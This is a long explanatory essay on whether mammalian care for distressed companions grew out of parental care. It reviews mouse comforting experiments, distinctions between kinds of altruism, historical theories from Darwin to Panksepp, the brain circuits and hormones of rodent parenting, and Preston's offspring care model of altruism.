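# Whether mammalian care for others is built on parental care

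## What it means to say that care for others is built on parental care

Mammal mothers feed their young milk, and most also warm, clean and defend them. The parental care system is the network of brain regions, hormones and learned responses that makes a mammal do this. Many mammals also care for individuals who are not their offspring. They groom a frightened companion or defend a member of the group, and humans give blood to strangers. Many biologists and philosophers have long held that this wider care grew out of parental care, so that empathy, friendship and even moral concern extend mechanisms that natural selection first shaped for raising young. Others trace care among adults to reciprocity, shared interests or play. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "built on", which covers several different claims.

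A common laboratory experiment provides the simplest example of the hypothesis. A researcher takes one of two male mice that share a cage, confines it in a small tube for half an hour, and puts it back. The cagemate begins to groom it, much as a mother mouse licks and grooms a pup. Biologists call the grooming of another individual allogrooming. During 30-minute reunions in *Increase in Comforting Behavior (Allogrooming) During Social Interaction in Male Mice* (2026), normal males groomed a companion for about 72 seconds if it had been in the tube and about 25 seconds if it had only spent time alone in another cage. Allogrooming helps the mouse that receives it. Earlier work reviewed in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (Sun, Hong and Wu, 2026) found that stressed mice calm down faster with a partner that can touch them.

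Similar movements aren't enough to show that the likeness between the cagemate and the mother is more than superficial, because mice use the same movements for plain cleaning. *Uncovering hidden prosocial behaviors underlying aggression motivation in mice and young children* reports that resident mice that had lost their sense of smell groomed an introduced mouse more when it had glue smeared on one side, and groomed that side more. They showed no liking for glue itself when offered a choice. Residents also cleaned paint off anaesthetised mice, which could not groom themselves. So a mouse that licks a stressed companion might be comforting it or cleaning it, and only the extra grooming after stress points toward comfort.

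### Altruism, contagion, concern and consolation

Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that it requires no intention to help. A worker honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder is altruistic in this sense, whether or not bees can have intentions.

Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains "for its own sake" by distinguishing instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street will want to go there. The desire to go there is instrumental, meaning it exists only because of the desire for espresso and the belief about Main Street. Chains of instrumental desires must end in ultimate desires,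 which rest on no further desire. A psychological altruist has at least one ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. Psychological egoism is the view that nobody has such a desire.

Psychological and biological altruism do not imply each other, and parental care is the standard illustration. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out that natural selection could well give parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Such parents would be psychological altruists, but their behaviour would not be biologically altruistic, because helping one's own offspring usually raises one's own reproductive success. If parental love already includes a desire for another's good, no special process was needed for that motive to evolve. A wider set of individuals only had to trigger it, without reducing the carer's reproductive success too much.

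The source of a desire may matter too. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish what a desire is for from how the animal acquired it. If an animal acquires an ultimate desire for others' welfare because having it brought rewards, they count the desire as altruistic, but only "non-classically" so, since the learning mechanism evolved to benefit the animal itself. On this view, a mouse that learned to groom others because grooming felt good would not be egoistic for that reason. Grooming times do not show whether a mouse has ultimate desires for others' welfare at all, which is a separate and harder question.

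Three further terms concern responses to another's distress.

Emotional contagion is taking on another animal's emotional state by perceiving it. A baby who starts to cry because the baby in the next cot is crying shows contagion without any concern for the other baby or attempt to help.

Empathic concern is a feeling for someone in need, directed at that person's welfare. A woman can feel it when she hears that a stranger now under anaesthetic will wake to terrible news, even though the stranger has no distress for her to catch and she can do nothing to help. The psychologist Daniel Batson argues that her concern brings psychological altruism with it, while an egoist replies that she only wants her own discomfort to end. Concern can also conflict with fairness. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* reviews experiments by Batson and others in which people who felt concern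 for one person favoured that person even when somebody else needed help more.

Consolation is friendly contact directed at a distressed individual by one who did not cause the distress. It is defined by behaviour, so an observer can record it without knowing the motive. A nurse who holds a frightened patient's hand because the job requires it is consoling the patient, but may feel neither the patient's fear nor any concern. Psychological altruism can occur when no one is distressed, as when a parent watches a contented child sleep and wants the child's life to go well.

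The primatologist Frans de Waal arranged these capacities like a Russian doll. In his model, as described in *The Evolution of Empathy and Women's Precarious Leadership Appointments*, contagion is the oldest, innermost layer, concern and consolation surround it, and the ability to take another's perspective is the outermost and most recent layer. Allogrooming in mice fits the behavioural definition of consolation, but it may rest on contagion alone. *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy* points out that in primates grooming relieves the groomer's distress as well as the recipient's, so an animal that has caught a companion's fear could groom just to calm itself.

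### Four readings of "built on"

The most direct reading, which can be called the shared-neuron reading, is that the same neurons now serve both care for young and comfort for adults. Researchers can test this by marking the cells that fire while an animal tends pups, silencing them, and observing how the animal responds to a stressed adult. Fangmiao Sun and colleagues did this in mice, and comforting fell, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* (2026). If comforting had not fallen, the shared-neuron reading would have been wrong, even if both behaviours activated the same region, because one small region contains many kinds of neuron. The two behaviours may also share only some of their neurons. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, traced the grooming of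 cagemates in pain to a path that runs from one part of the hypothalamus through the amygdala to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain source of dopamine. If that path works without the neurons for parenting, at least one of the pathways for comfort does not depend on them.

The co-option reading is a historical claim that care for adults evolved by reusing mechanisms that selection first produced for care of young. The evidence has to come from comparing species. The reading predicts that adults comfort one another only in lineages that already had parental care, and that many species have parental care without such comforting. A species whose adults console each other but whose ancestors never tended young would be strong evidence against it.

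Good evidence for another origin would also count against the claim that care for others is built on parental care. *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy* presents a model in which an animal works out what another is doing or feeling by running its own circuits as if it were the other. Contagion is a product of this simulation, and helping follows either because cooperation pays or because the animal fails to suppress the response it has simulated. Parental care plays no special part in the model. *Caring animals and care ethics*, however, cites the argument that long dealings between parents and offspring were a main setting for the evolution of empathy, since a parent who reads its young well raises more of them. It also reports that researchers have found contagion in pigs, chimpanzees, geese, dogs, mice, rats, prairie voles and chickens. This list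 fits the co-option reading but hardly tests it, because every species on it is a mammal or bird that rears its young.

A third possibility is that each individual learns to care by being cared for. A mouse would then comfort others because its mother licked it, and there may be no inherited link between parental care and comforting others. Researchers can test this by varying the care that young animals receive, for instance by moving pups between attentive and inattentive mothers. If pups that receive little licking still grow up to comfort others normally, that would be evidence against this explanation.

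In a related test on adults, Sun and colleagues stressed male mice, let some have contact with a partner, and kept others behind a wire mesh through which they could see, hear and smell the partner. Later each male met a different mouse that was under stress. The males that had received contact groomed it for longer, and in a companion experiment the amount of grooming a male had received predicted how much he gave back to his original helper. Dulling the sense of touch weakened the effect. But the males behind the mesh still groomed stressed partners more than unstressed ones, having given comfort before made no difference, and experience had no effect in females. Sun and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is largely innate, and being groomed seems to increase it rather than create it, at least in adulthood.

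Evidence from earlier in life is more suggestive and harder to interpret. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* reports lasting damage to helping behavior in mice isolated during adolescence, and *A context-dependent switch from sensing to feeling in the primate amygdala* cites the irreversible emotional and social deficits of children deprived of touch in Romanian orphanages. Both cases show that social development needs company, but not whether parental care in particular matters, since isolation and institutional neglect remove almost everything else as well.

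Finally, parenting and comforting may both draw on general social circuits. Any friendly contact requires an animal to recognise its own kind, tolerate closeness and find touch pleasant. If parenting and comforting share only these general circuits, silencing the shared cells should also disrupt mating, play or ordinary huddling. Effects limited to parenting and comforting count against this explanation. UCLA Health says that mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting adults, and that general sociability did not explain the link. That is some evidence for a more specific connection, though the cells could still have other social uses that nobody has yet looked for.

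These readings can be true together. The same neurons might serve both behaviours because comforting came to use parental cells, or because parenting and comforting each came to use cells for handling friendly touch. The shared-neuron reading can therefore be true even if the co-option reading is false, although popular accounts often infer one from the other.

### Homology, analogy and co-option

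Two traits are homologous if both descend from a single trait in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm descend from the same ancestral forelimb. They are analogous if they evolved separately under similar demands, as the wings of birds and insects did. If mice and humans both comfort others in distress, the behaviour could be homologous or analogous, and we could infer much about one species from the other only if it were homologous.

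Co-option is the evolutionary reuse of a trait for a function it was not first selected for. In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) complained that biologists used "adaptation" both for traits that selection had built for their current function and for traits that are merely useful now. They kept "adaptation" for the first group and coined "exaptation" for useful traits that arose for another function, or for none, and were later co-opted.

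One of their examples is alpha-lactalbumin, a protein that helps to make milk sugar. Its gene evolved in the ancestors of mammals from a copy of the gene for lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria and occurs in most bodily secretions. The copy acquired a new use, and selection then refined it for that use. Similarly, the basic machinery of care for adults could be an exaptation, with later adaptations added, such as a tendency to respond to some adults and ignore others.

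Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) argues that a change of function is an ordinary part of adaptation and needs no special word. Its example is the wings of penguins, which selection reshaped from flying to swimming. The point about evidence still holds, because what a trait does today and what it first evolved to do are separate questions with or without the term.

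Shared brain regions alone cannot show which function came first. Gould and Vrba describe the black heron, an African bird that uses its wings both to fly and to shade shallow water so that it can see fish. Dissecting the wing would not show which use came first. Biologists know that flight did because closely related species have much the same wings but do not fish this way. Darwin reasoned similarly about the gaps between the skull bones of newborn mammals. The gaps ease birth, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to climb out of an egg, have them too, so the gaps cannot have evolved to ease birth.

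A brain scan or an experiment that silences neurons in one species can show that parental care and care for others use some of the same circuits. But the same overlap would appear if parenting had come to use older circuits for living with other adults. To establish which came first, researchers need species in which one behaviour occurs without the other, and behaviour leaves few fossils to help them.

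### The idea from Darwin to Panksepp

In an early private notebook, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin listed parental, conjugal and social instincts together and described them all as feelings of love, sympathy or benevolence that lead an animal to act for others to its own disadvantage. Later, in *The Descent of Man* (first published in 1871), he suggested that the social feelings grew out of the parental ones. He wrote that pleasure in company is probably "an extension of the parental or filial affections", because the social instinct seems to develop when the young stay with their parents for a long time. He attributed this extension partly to habit and chiefly to natural selection, so his account includes both the learning reading and the co-option reading.

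Darwin also saw difficulties. He distinguished love from sympathy: a mother may passionately love her sleeping infant, but she can hardly be said to sympathise with it. He thought that lions and tigers sympathise with their own young when they suffer, but with no other animal. He also thought that even earwigs, and some spiders and starfish, have parental affection or something that takes its place. If he was right, parental care is far from enough to produce care for companions, and the hypothesis has to explain what else social species had. His own explanation was that where living together protected animals from danger, those that most enjoyed company survived best.

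In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), the psychologist William McDougall made the bolder claim that the parental instinct and its "tender emotion" were the "main and absolutely essential root" of generosity, gratitude, pity and all altruistic conduct. He was arguing against Alexander Bain, who had said that a mother's tenderness is as self-regarding as the pleasure of wine. McDougall answered that if love were disguised self-interest, children should love their parents more than their parents love them, since children benefit more from the relationship.

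McDougall also proposed that the cry of distress, rather than the child itself, triggers the parental instinct, so any child's cry can set it off. In his account, the response then extends by resemblance to young animals and to adults in distress. He thought that the urge to protect turns into anger when something blocks it, and that this anger on behalf of the weak is the source of moral indignation and so of justice.

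The focus on distress was an advance because it gave the theory a trigger that researchers could look for. The theory's weak point was resemblance, which rules out very little if, as McDougall remarked, even very small cups and chairs arouse the tender emotion in some women. He also held that the instinct is decidedly weaker in men, which leads to the simple prediction that females should comfort others more. That prediction does not hold in mice. Sun and colleagues found that stressed females received much less grooming from female partners than stressed males received from male partners.

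In *Love and Hate* (1970), the Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt returned to comparisons between species. He argued that friendly bonds between adults arose with care of the young, and he pointed to gestures that seem to come from that care, such as kissing, which he traced to mouth-to-mouth feeding. As a contrast he used marine iguanas, which crowd together on the rocks of the Galápagos but do not rear their young and show no friendly contact as adults. This is the right kind of evidence for the co-option reading, but one lizard differs from a mammal in far too many ways for the comparison to establish it.

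The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed that mammals inherit a small set of ancient emotional circuits, including one that drives nurturing, which he called CARE, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. *Increased activation in the bilateral anterior insulae in response to others* notes that Panksepp stressed the brain's own opioids in explaining attachment, and that later theories shifted the emphasis to oxytocin, a peptide with roles in birth, nursing and bonding. Experimenters now had specific circuits and chemicals to manipulate, and Stephanie Preston's offspring care model and Patricia Churchland's account of morality would both draw on these. The same paper mentions a narrower theory that a general capacity for empathy grew out of parenting because human children stay dependent for so long. That theory may explain something about people, but it cannot explain care for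 others in mice, whose pups are weaned at about three weeks.

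## How the mammalian brain produces care for young

To test whether comfort between adults depends on the parental care system, researchers need to know how that system works in parents. They know most about it in mice and rats, and have learned much of this by studying retrieval. When a mouse pup ends up outside the nest and gives ultrasonic calls, an adult picks it up in her mouth and carries it back. Retrieval is easy to time. Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023), in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, found that virgin female mice took about eight minutes on average to retrieve a pup, while females late in pregnancy took about 40 seconds.

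### From the call to the nest

An adult hears and smells a stray pup before she touches it. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, review the routes these signals take through the rodent brain. Signals from the pup's calls reach the auditory cortex, and female mice need the left auditory cortex to find pups efficiently by sound. A relay in the thalamus also carries these signals to neurons in the hypothalamus that release oxytocin. Odour signals travel from the olfactory bulb to the amygdala and to a small, closely connected region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST). Once the adult reaches the pup, she also detects chemicals in its saliva and feels its body. Touch matters for retrieval, since female rats retrieve pups poorly when the skin around their mouths is numbed.

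A mother rat that loses one sense still responds to pups almost normally, but one that loses two or more responds poorly. The cry of distress, which McDougall thought triggered the parental instinct, is only one of several cues in rodents. Mother mice approach most readily when a call comes with a pup's smell. This is a problem for the hypothesis that care for others is built on parental care, because a stressed adult neither smells nor feels like a pup. If the parental care system also leads animals to comfort adults, it must respond to other cues as well.

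The same pup can attract one adult and repel another, and the difference seems to arise partly in the amygdala and the BNST. Stimulating one group of inhibitory neurons in the amygdala made female mice groom pups. Weak stimulation had the same effect in males, but strong stimulation could make them kill pups. In rats that have recently given birth, damaging or silencing the BNST disrupts pup retrieval.

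Distress calls also activate a path from the BNST to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant experience. Neurons on this path are active when mice retrieve pups, and damage to the habenula in first-time mothers disrupts retrieval. So a mouse may fetch a calling pup partly because the calls are unpleasant. Egoists attribute the same kind of motive to people who help others.

Signals from these regions converge on the medial preoptic area (MPOA), at the front of the hypothalamus. The MPOA sends signals to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps carry out instinctive actions. Different parts of the periaqueductal gray contribute to different acts. In nursing rats, damage towards the front disrupts pup retrieval, and damage further back reduces the arched nursing posture. Jamieson and Kohl say that far less is known about how this last stage turns a readiness to care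 into a sequence of movements than about the regions that promote or suppress care.

### The medial preoptic area

Female rats with a damaged medial preoptic area (MPOA) stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, though they can still move and perceive their surroundings. Stimulating the region electrically, or delivering hormones directly to it, can make virgin females and males behave like mothers. But the MPOA also contributes to mating and the control of body temperature, and a lesion destroys the neurons for all of these, so researchers have looked for genes that mark the neurons for parenting.

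Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, found that many of the MPOA neurons active during parenting make galanin, a small signalling molecule. They used a virus to deliver a toxin that killed only galanin neurons. Virgin females that lost more than half of these neurons cared for pups much less, and many attacked them. Of the mated males with similar losses, 2 of 14 cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Killing a comparable share of another kind of MPOA neuron had no effect on parenting.

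In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues made galanin neurons fire by shining light on them whenever a virgin male touched a pup. The light prevented attacks in 16 of 18 trials, and the males groomed the pups instead. Without the light, the same males attacked in 18 of 19 trials.

Galanin is an imperfect marker of the neurons involved in parenting. Fewer than half of the MPOA neurons that were active during parenting made galanin, and in females only about a quarter of the galanin neurons were active during parenting. Males that lost galanin neurons also mated less. If silencing galanin neurons disrupts two behaviours, that doesn't necessarily mean the same individual neurons serve both.

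Wu and colleagues used a better method to address that question. An active neuron makes a short-lived molecule that appears first in its nucleus and later in the rest of the cell, so one brain slice can show which neurons were active in each of two recent episodes. When males repeated a behaviour, about 70% of the active MPOA neurons were active both times. When they mated once and cared for pups once, only 20–30% were. These figures are a useful comparison for any claim that parenting and another behaviour share neurons.

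Two other markers identify partly different cells. Neurons with an oestrogen receptor are especially important for approaching and retrieving pups, and Fang and colleagues found that activating their connection to the ventral tegmental area makes mice retrieve pups immediately. But *Medial preoptic area in mice is capable of mediating sexually dimorphic behaviors regardless of gender* reports that about half of all MPOA neurons have this receptor, so it is not specific to neurons involved in parenting. The sexes may also differ. *Reproductive function and behaviors*, a review of oestrogen receptors in the brain, describes an experiment in which male mice kept retrieving pups after losing these neurons, although stimulating the neurons triggered retrieval.

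The other marker is the calcitonin receptor. Neurons that carry it are active both in mothers and in mice that care for another's young, and silencing them disrupts maternal behaviour. In mothers, most of these neurons also have the oestrogen receptor, but only about a fifth make galanin.

Where a neuron sends its signals matters as well as which genes it uses. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, showed that galanin neurons form largely separate pools, each connected to different parts of the brain. They activated one connection at a time with light:

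| Connection activated | Effect on behaviour towards pups | Effect on behaviour towards adults |
|---|---|---|
| To the periaqueductal gray | More grooming and sniffing, and fewer attacks by males | None found |
| To the ventral tegmental area | More climbing over a barrier to reach pups, but no more care once there | None found |
| To the medial amygdala | Almost none | Males fought less, and females investigated a male intruder less |

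Silencing the first two connections in virgin females had the opposite effects, reducing grooming in one case and barrier crossing in the other. Wanting to reach a pup is therefore separable from caring for it. Activating the connection to the ventral tegmental area made virgin males climb the barrier more often, but they still attacked the pups on the other side.

The results for adults fit poorly with a simple version of the hypothesis that care for others is built on parental care. Galanin neurons as a whole hardly responded when mice met other adults, and the connection to the amygdala made mice less interested in other adults. At least part of the parental care system seems to draw a parent's attention away from adults. However, none of the adults in these tests was in distress, and other MPOA neurons may respond differently.

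### How pups become rewarding

Caring for pups takes time and energy that a mother could use for eating or resting, so something has to make her seek them out. Female rats will press a lever to get access to pups, and Jamieson and Kohl report that they can press more often for pups than for cocaine. This comparison depends on the dose of cocaine, and it measures how hard a rat will work for a pup rather than what she feels when she gets one.

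Much of this motivation depends on dopamine, which neurons in the ventral tegmental area release into the nucleus accumbens. Mother rats retrieve pups less when experimenters deplete the mothers' dopamine, temporarily silence the ventral tegmental area, or block dopamine receptors in the outer part of the accumbens.

Dopamine also helps animals learn to care for young. Xie (2022) recorded dopamine neurons in virgin female mice that lived with a new mother, and tested daily how well the virgins retrieved pups. According to Jamieson and Kohl, dopamine activity in virgins peaks when they touch a pup and declines as they become better at retrieving. Suppressing it during contact makes later retrieval worse. A learning signal should decline as the animal improves, because the animal needs it less.

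*A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (Clarkson et al., 2026) connects this reward system to prolactin, a hormone needed for making milk. The researchers studied MPOA neurons that respond to prolactin and connect to the ventral tegmental area. These neurons became active when mice interacted with pups. Stimulating them released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and made virgin females spend more time with pups. Inhibiting them blocked the dopamine release that pups normally cause. When the researchers removed prolactin's action on this pathway, mothers did not show the usual increase in contact with pups after birth.

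Michael Perkinson, who co-led the study, said that prolactin makes time with a newborn "feel rewarding rather than just necessary" (AZoLifeSciences, *Study Identifies a Brain Pathway That Drives Maternal Reward and Bonding*, 2026). The experiments support this claim if "rewarding" refers to dopamine and motivation, but they did not measure feelings.

The result also differs from that of Kohl and colleagues, who found that the galanin neurons connecting to the ventral tegmental area showed no significant change in activity during parenting. Perhaps most of the neurons that link pups to reward have prolactin receptors and do not make galanin. That would be another reason not to treat galanin neurons as the whole system.

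### How pregnancy and birth prepare a mother

Pregnancy raises levels of oestradiol and progesterone, two hormones from the ovaries. To separate the hormones' effects from those of practice, Ammari and colleagues tested some females repeatedly through pregnancy, some only before mating and late in pregnancy, and some only once, late in pregnancy. Care improved in all three groups. Females without ovaries, tested over a similar period, did not improve in the same way, so the hormones must cause most of the improvement.

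Ammari and colleagues then deleted the receptor for one hormone or the other from MPOA galanin neurons. Virgins behaved as before, but the improvement during pregnancy disappeared and did not return after birth. Recordings showed that oestradiol made the neurons less active at rest but easier to excite, while progesterone gave them more connections from other neurons. Together these changes made the neurons respond more strongly and selectively to pups. The extra connections remained a month after birth, when hormone levels had returned to normal.

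The order of the hormones also matters. Rats without ovaries need less oestradiol to start maternal behaviour if they have first had several days of progesterone. In mice, oestradiol starts this behaviour within hours once progesterone has been withdrawn.

Prolactin and related hormones from the placenta act on the MPOA during pregnancy, and prolactin stays high after birth. Mice without prolactin receptors in the MPOA do not care for their pups, although they still produce milk. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, mothers without the receptors in a nearby group of neurons retrieved pups more slowly but groomed them, crouched over them and built nests normally. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that prolactin also excited 11 of 13 galanin neurons from virgin male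 mice.

Oxytocin rises at birth, when it makes the uterus contract, and the MPOA and BNST temporarily gain more receptors for it. Blocking oxytocin in the brains of rats and sheep delays the start of maternal behaviour. Mothers that deliver by Caesarean section, and so miss some of the signals of birth, take longer to start retrieving pups, and extra oxytocin partly corrects this delay. Once a mother is caring for her young, however, losing oxytocin has little effect on her care.

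A first-time mother may have to overcome an initial aversion to pups. Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024), in *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset of maternal behavior*, describe oxytocin as turning this aversion into attraction, and note that mice without its receptor abandon their first litters. After that, dopamine and the lasting changes of pregnancy may be enough to sustain care.

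Tsuneoka, Yoshihara and colleagues (2022), in *Oxytocin Facilitates Allomaternal Behavior under Stress in Laboratory Mice*, found an even smaller role for oxytocin. They bred mice lacking the oxytocin receptor and two receptors for vasopressin, a closely related peptide that might otherwise have compensated. The mothers could not release milk, but they behaved towards pups almost exactly as their littermates did. These females had met pups on four days before mating, which may have helped them past the stage at which oxytocin matters most. But virgins also behaved normally, so prior exposure is unlikely to explain everything.

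Tsuneoka and colleagues found a difference under stress. Immediately after being restrained, virgin females without the oxytocin receptor retrieved fewer pups than normal females did. The females without the receptor were no more anxious in standard tests and had no larger rise in stress hormones, so oxytocin seems to protect care from stress, and not simply by calming the animal. Because established parental care hardly needs oxytocin, finding that blocking oxytocin reduces comforting between adults would, on its own, be weak evidence that comforting uses the parental care system.

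### Care without parenthood

Pregnancy is only one way to activate the parental care system. Virgin female rats usually avoid or ignore pups at first, but after repeated exposure they begin to retrieve them, lick them and crouch over them as if to nurse. Researchers call this sensitisation, and its effects can last for weeks or months. It also works in males, and in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland. Because the system doesn't depend on pregnancy, it could also help explain why a male mouse grooms a stressed cagemate.

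Sensitisation seems to change the same network that pregnancy changes. In virgin mice, repeated contact with pups increases activity in the MPOA and in oxytocin neurons, weakens pathways that make pups aversive, and engages dopamine neurons. But it does not fully replace motherhood, as *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* notes that virgin female mice are less motivated by pups than nursing mothers are. Laboratory mice also make care look easier than it is in nature, because virgin females of laboratory strains often look after pups spontaneously, whereas most wild virgin females kill them.

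Virgin females that live with a mother and her litter start retrieving pups sooner. They learn partly by watching the mother, and partly because she herds them towards the pups or the nest. In a recent preprint, however, virgins also became more parental after watching videos of adult mice that were not caring for pups, so general social arousal may explain some of the apparent learning by observation.

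Young mice don't seem to need either kind of experience to care for pups. In a 2025 preprint by Jamieson and colleagues, which the later review describes, mice of both sexes abruptly began caring for pups between the 14th and 15th days of life, whatever their earlier social experience. At the same time, immune cells in the brain removed some of the connections to MPOA galanin neurons, and the neurons began to respond to pups. Males usually stop caring for pups and attack them as virgin adults, but they become parental around the time their own young are born.

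Jamieson and Kohl estimate that fathers help to raise young in only 3–5% of mammal species, while animals other than the parents do so in 30–50%. They argue that mothers, fathers and helpers probably use the same brain system under different conditions. The hypothesis that care for others is built on parental care depends on this, because a system that worked only in parents could not produce care among friends or strangers.

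Many animals that help raise young are caring for their younger siblings, and helping relatives can spread the helper's own genes. Virgin laboratory mice also retrieve unfamiliar pups, which shows that the brain's parental care system can respond to young outside the family. But the recipients in all these cases are infants, so this evidence is not enough to show that care for others in general is built on parental care.

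### Sheep, marmosets and humans

There is also causal evidence from animals other than rodents, though less of it. In sheep, temporarily silencing the BNST impairs both the start and the continuation of maternal behaviour, and MPOA experiments agree with those in rats. Ewes also care selectively for their own lambs. A ewe learns her lamb's smell in the hours after birth, and silencing part of her amygdala during that time disrupts the memory. The care shown by a mouse that will retrieve an unfamiliar pup seems a better starting point for wider care than care that depends on recognising one particular infant.

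The best evidence from a primate comes from common marmosets, small monkeys in which fathers and older siblings help to carry the infants, usually twins. Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*, found that carrying infants burdens the carriers, which eat, play and move about less. Four weeks after birth, the twins together weigh about 30% as much as a parent and over 40% as much as a younger sibling. Many carriers eventually bite the infant or rub it against the cage to make it let go.

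Shinozuka and colleagues found that, in marmosets, neurons with the calcitonin receptor in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) became active during infant care, as they do in mice. Helpers with lesions in this part of the MPOA carried and tolerated infants less, but their health and the other social behaviours the researchers measured did not change. This suggests that the region does something more specific than support friendly contact in general. The study was not designed to test whether marmosets also need the region to comfort adults.

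In humans, almost all the evidence is correlational. In brain scans of mothers, infant cues activate the ventral tegmental area and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The response is often stronger to a mother's own infant, and it varies with measures of attachment. In other studies, changes in grey matter during pregnancy correlate with hormone levels, and the pattern of oestradiol and progesterone late in pregnancy predicts how sensitively a mother later responds to her baby.

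These findings are consistent with the animal experiments, but they do not show that the brain activity or the hormones cause the care. Spending more time with her baby might instead strengthen a mother's brain response. Scans also combine the activity of many neurons, so they cannot distinguish the cell types that matter in mice. Perkinson told AZoLifeSciences that the prolactin findings point to "a brain pathway that isn't switching on as expected" in parents who struggle to bond with a baby. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but his team's experiments were on mice.

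## The offspring care model of altruism and its predictions

A man who pulls a stranger out of a river and a mouse who fetches a pup both go to someone helpless and bring them to safety. The psychologist Stephanie Preston thinks this likeness comes from a shared mechanism. Her offspring care model traces the urge to help others in need to the parental care system. She presented the model in a review, *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013), and developed it in a book, *The Altruistic Urge* (2022), as the Altruistic Response Model. Preston is more precise than McDougall about when people should feel this urge, so her model is easier to test.

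### Preston's argument

Her argument has five steps:

1. Mammals bear helpless young, so natural selection favoured adults who felt a strong urge to approach a distressed infant and protect it.
2. Two opposed tendencies control this response. Adults often avoid unfamiliar infants at first, and either the hormones of birth or repeated exposure to infants shifts them from avoidance to approach.
3. The system responds to signs of need as well as to kinship, so animals that have never been parents can retrieve and protect unrelated young.
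4. Human rescue resembles retrieval. Someone vulnerable is in distress and needs help at once, and the observer knows what to do.
5. A stranger who shows similar signs, even an adult, can therefore trigger the same urge in people.

The experiments on virgin rats and mice support the model's claims about avoidance and unrelated young. The similarity between retrieval and rescue is weaker evidence, because getting anything out of danger means going to it and moving it. People do the same when they carry paintings out of burning museums, which probably has little to do with parental care.

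*Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* applies the model to heroic rescues and notes that the circuits for retrieving young largely overlap with the brain's general circuits for motivation and reward. This overlap makes the model plausible but hard to test in humans. If a woman's nucleus accumbens is active while she gives to charity, she may be using the parental care system, or she may find giving rewarding in the same way as food or money. Activity in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) would be more specific evidence, since rodents need that region to retrieve their young.

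The argument also doesn't explain why natural selection let the response extend to strangers. Frans de Waal raised this problem in a comment on *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009), in which Daniel Batson proposed that empathic concern comes from a generalised form of parental care. De Waal found a parental origin plausible, but said that extending the mechanism to unrelated adults would still need some survival advantage. Batson replied that it was enough for there to be no strong selection against it. He suggested that the shared raising and feeding of children among early humans, described by the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, could have been an intermediate step. Batson's reply works well for help that involves little effort or risk. It is less convincing for dangerous rescues, which selection should oppose unless they were rare or usually saved relatives.

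Preston accepts that kinship and reciprocity explain why some forms of altruism evolved. According to a review of her book in Inside Story, she objects that these theories don't identify the mechanism that makes someone help, and she offers her own mechanism as one of several. *Parenting and Beyond* proposes more broadly that a single caregiving system, founded on parental care, regulates all forms of compassion. Preston's model is easier to refute because it implies that the urge to help should be weak in many situations.

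### What the model predicts

In an interview on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2024), Preston said that you feel the urge to jump in when someone vulnerable needs immediate care that you know how to give, especially if you know them or are bonded with them. So people should help more when the victim is more vulnerable, more visibly distressed and more like an infant, when the need is more immediate, and when they are more confident that they can meet it.

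The model also has implications for who helps. In *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, a study from Preston's group, Vickers, Seidler and colleagues (2023) expect stronger responses in women, people of reproductive age, people who have cared for children and people with the physical skills for the rescue.

Suppose a woman is walking beside a canal. She might see a three-year-old fall in near the bank, see a grown man fall in at the same place, or read on her phone about a famine in another country.

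| Feature | Child in the canal | Man in the canal | Distant famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Very high | High while he is in the water | Very high |
| Distress she can perceive | Strong | Strong | Only what the report conveys |
| Infant-like features | Yes | No | In some victims |
| Time left to help | Seconds | Seconds | Weeks or months |
| Her confidence that she can act | High, since she can lift the child out | Low, since he could pull her under | Low, since she cannot see what her money does |

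The model predicts that she will feel the strongest urge to help the child and the weakest urge to relieve the famine, although the famine threatens far more lives. Her urge to help the man should grow if a lifebuoy is hanging on the railing, because she then knows what to do. The famine report should move her more if it shows one hungry child and explains what a donation would buy today.

But someone who knew nothing about the parental care system could make the same predictions. A child cannot swim and weighs little, so the child needs help more and is easier and safer to rescue. The lifebuoy also makes helping the man easier and safer. Testing the model against a theory based on need or on the effort and risk of helping requires cases in which these stay the same and only a feature specific to parental care changes, such as how infant-like the victim looks.

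### Children, dogs and infant-like faces

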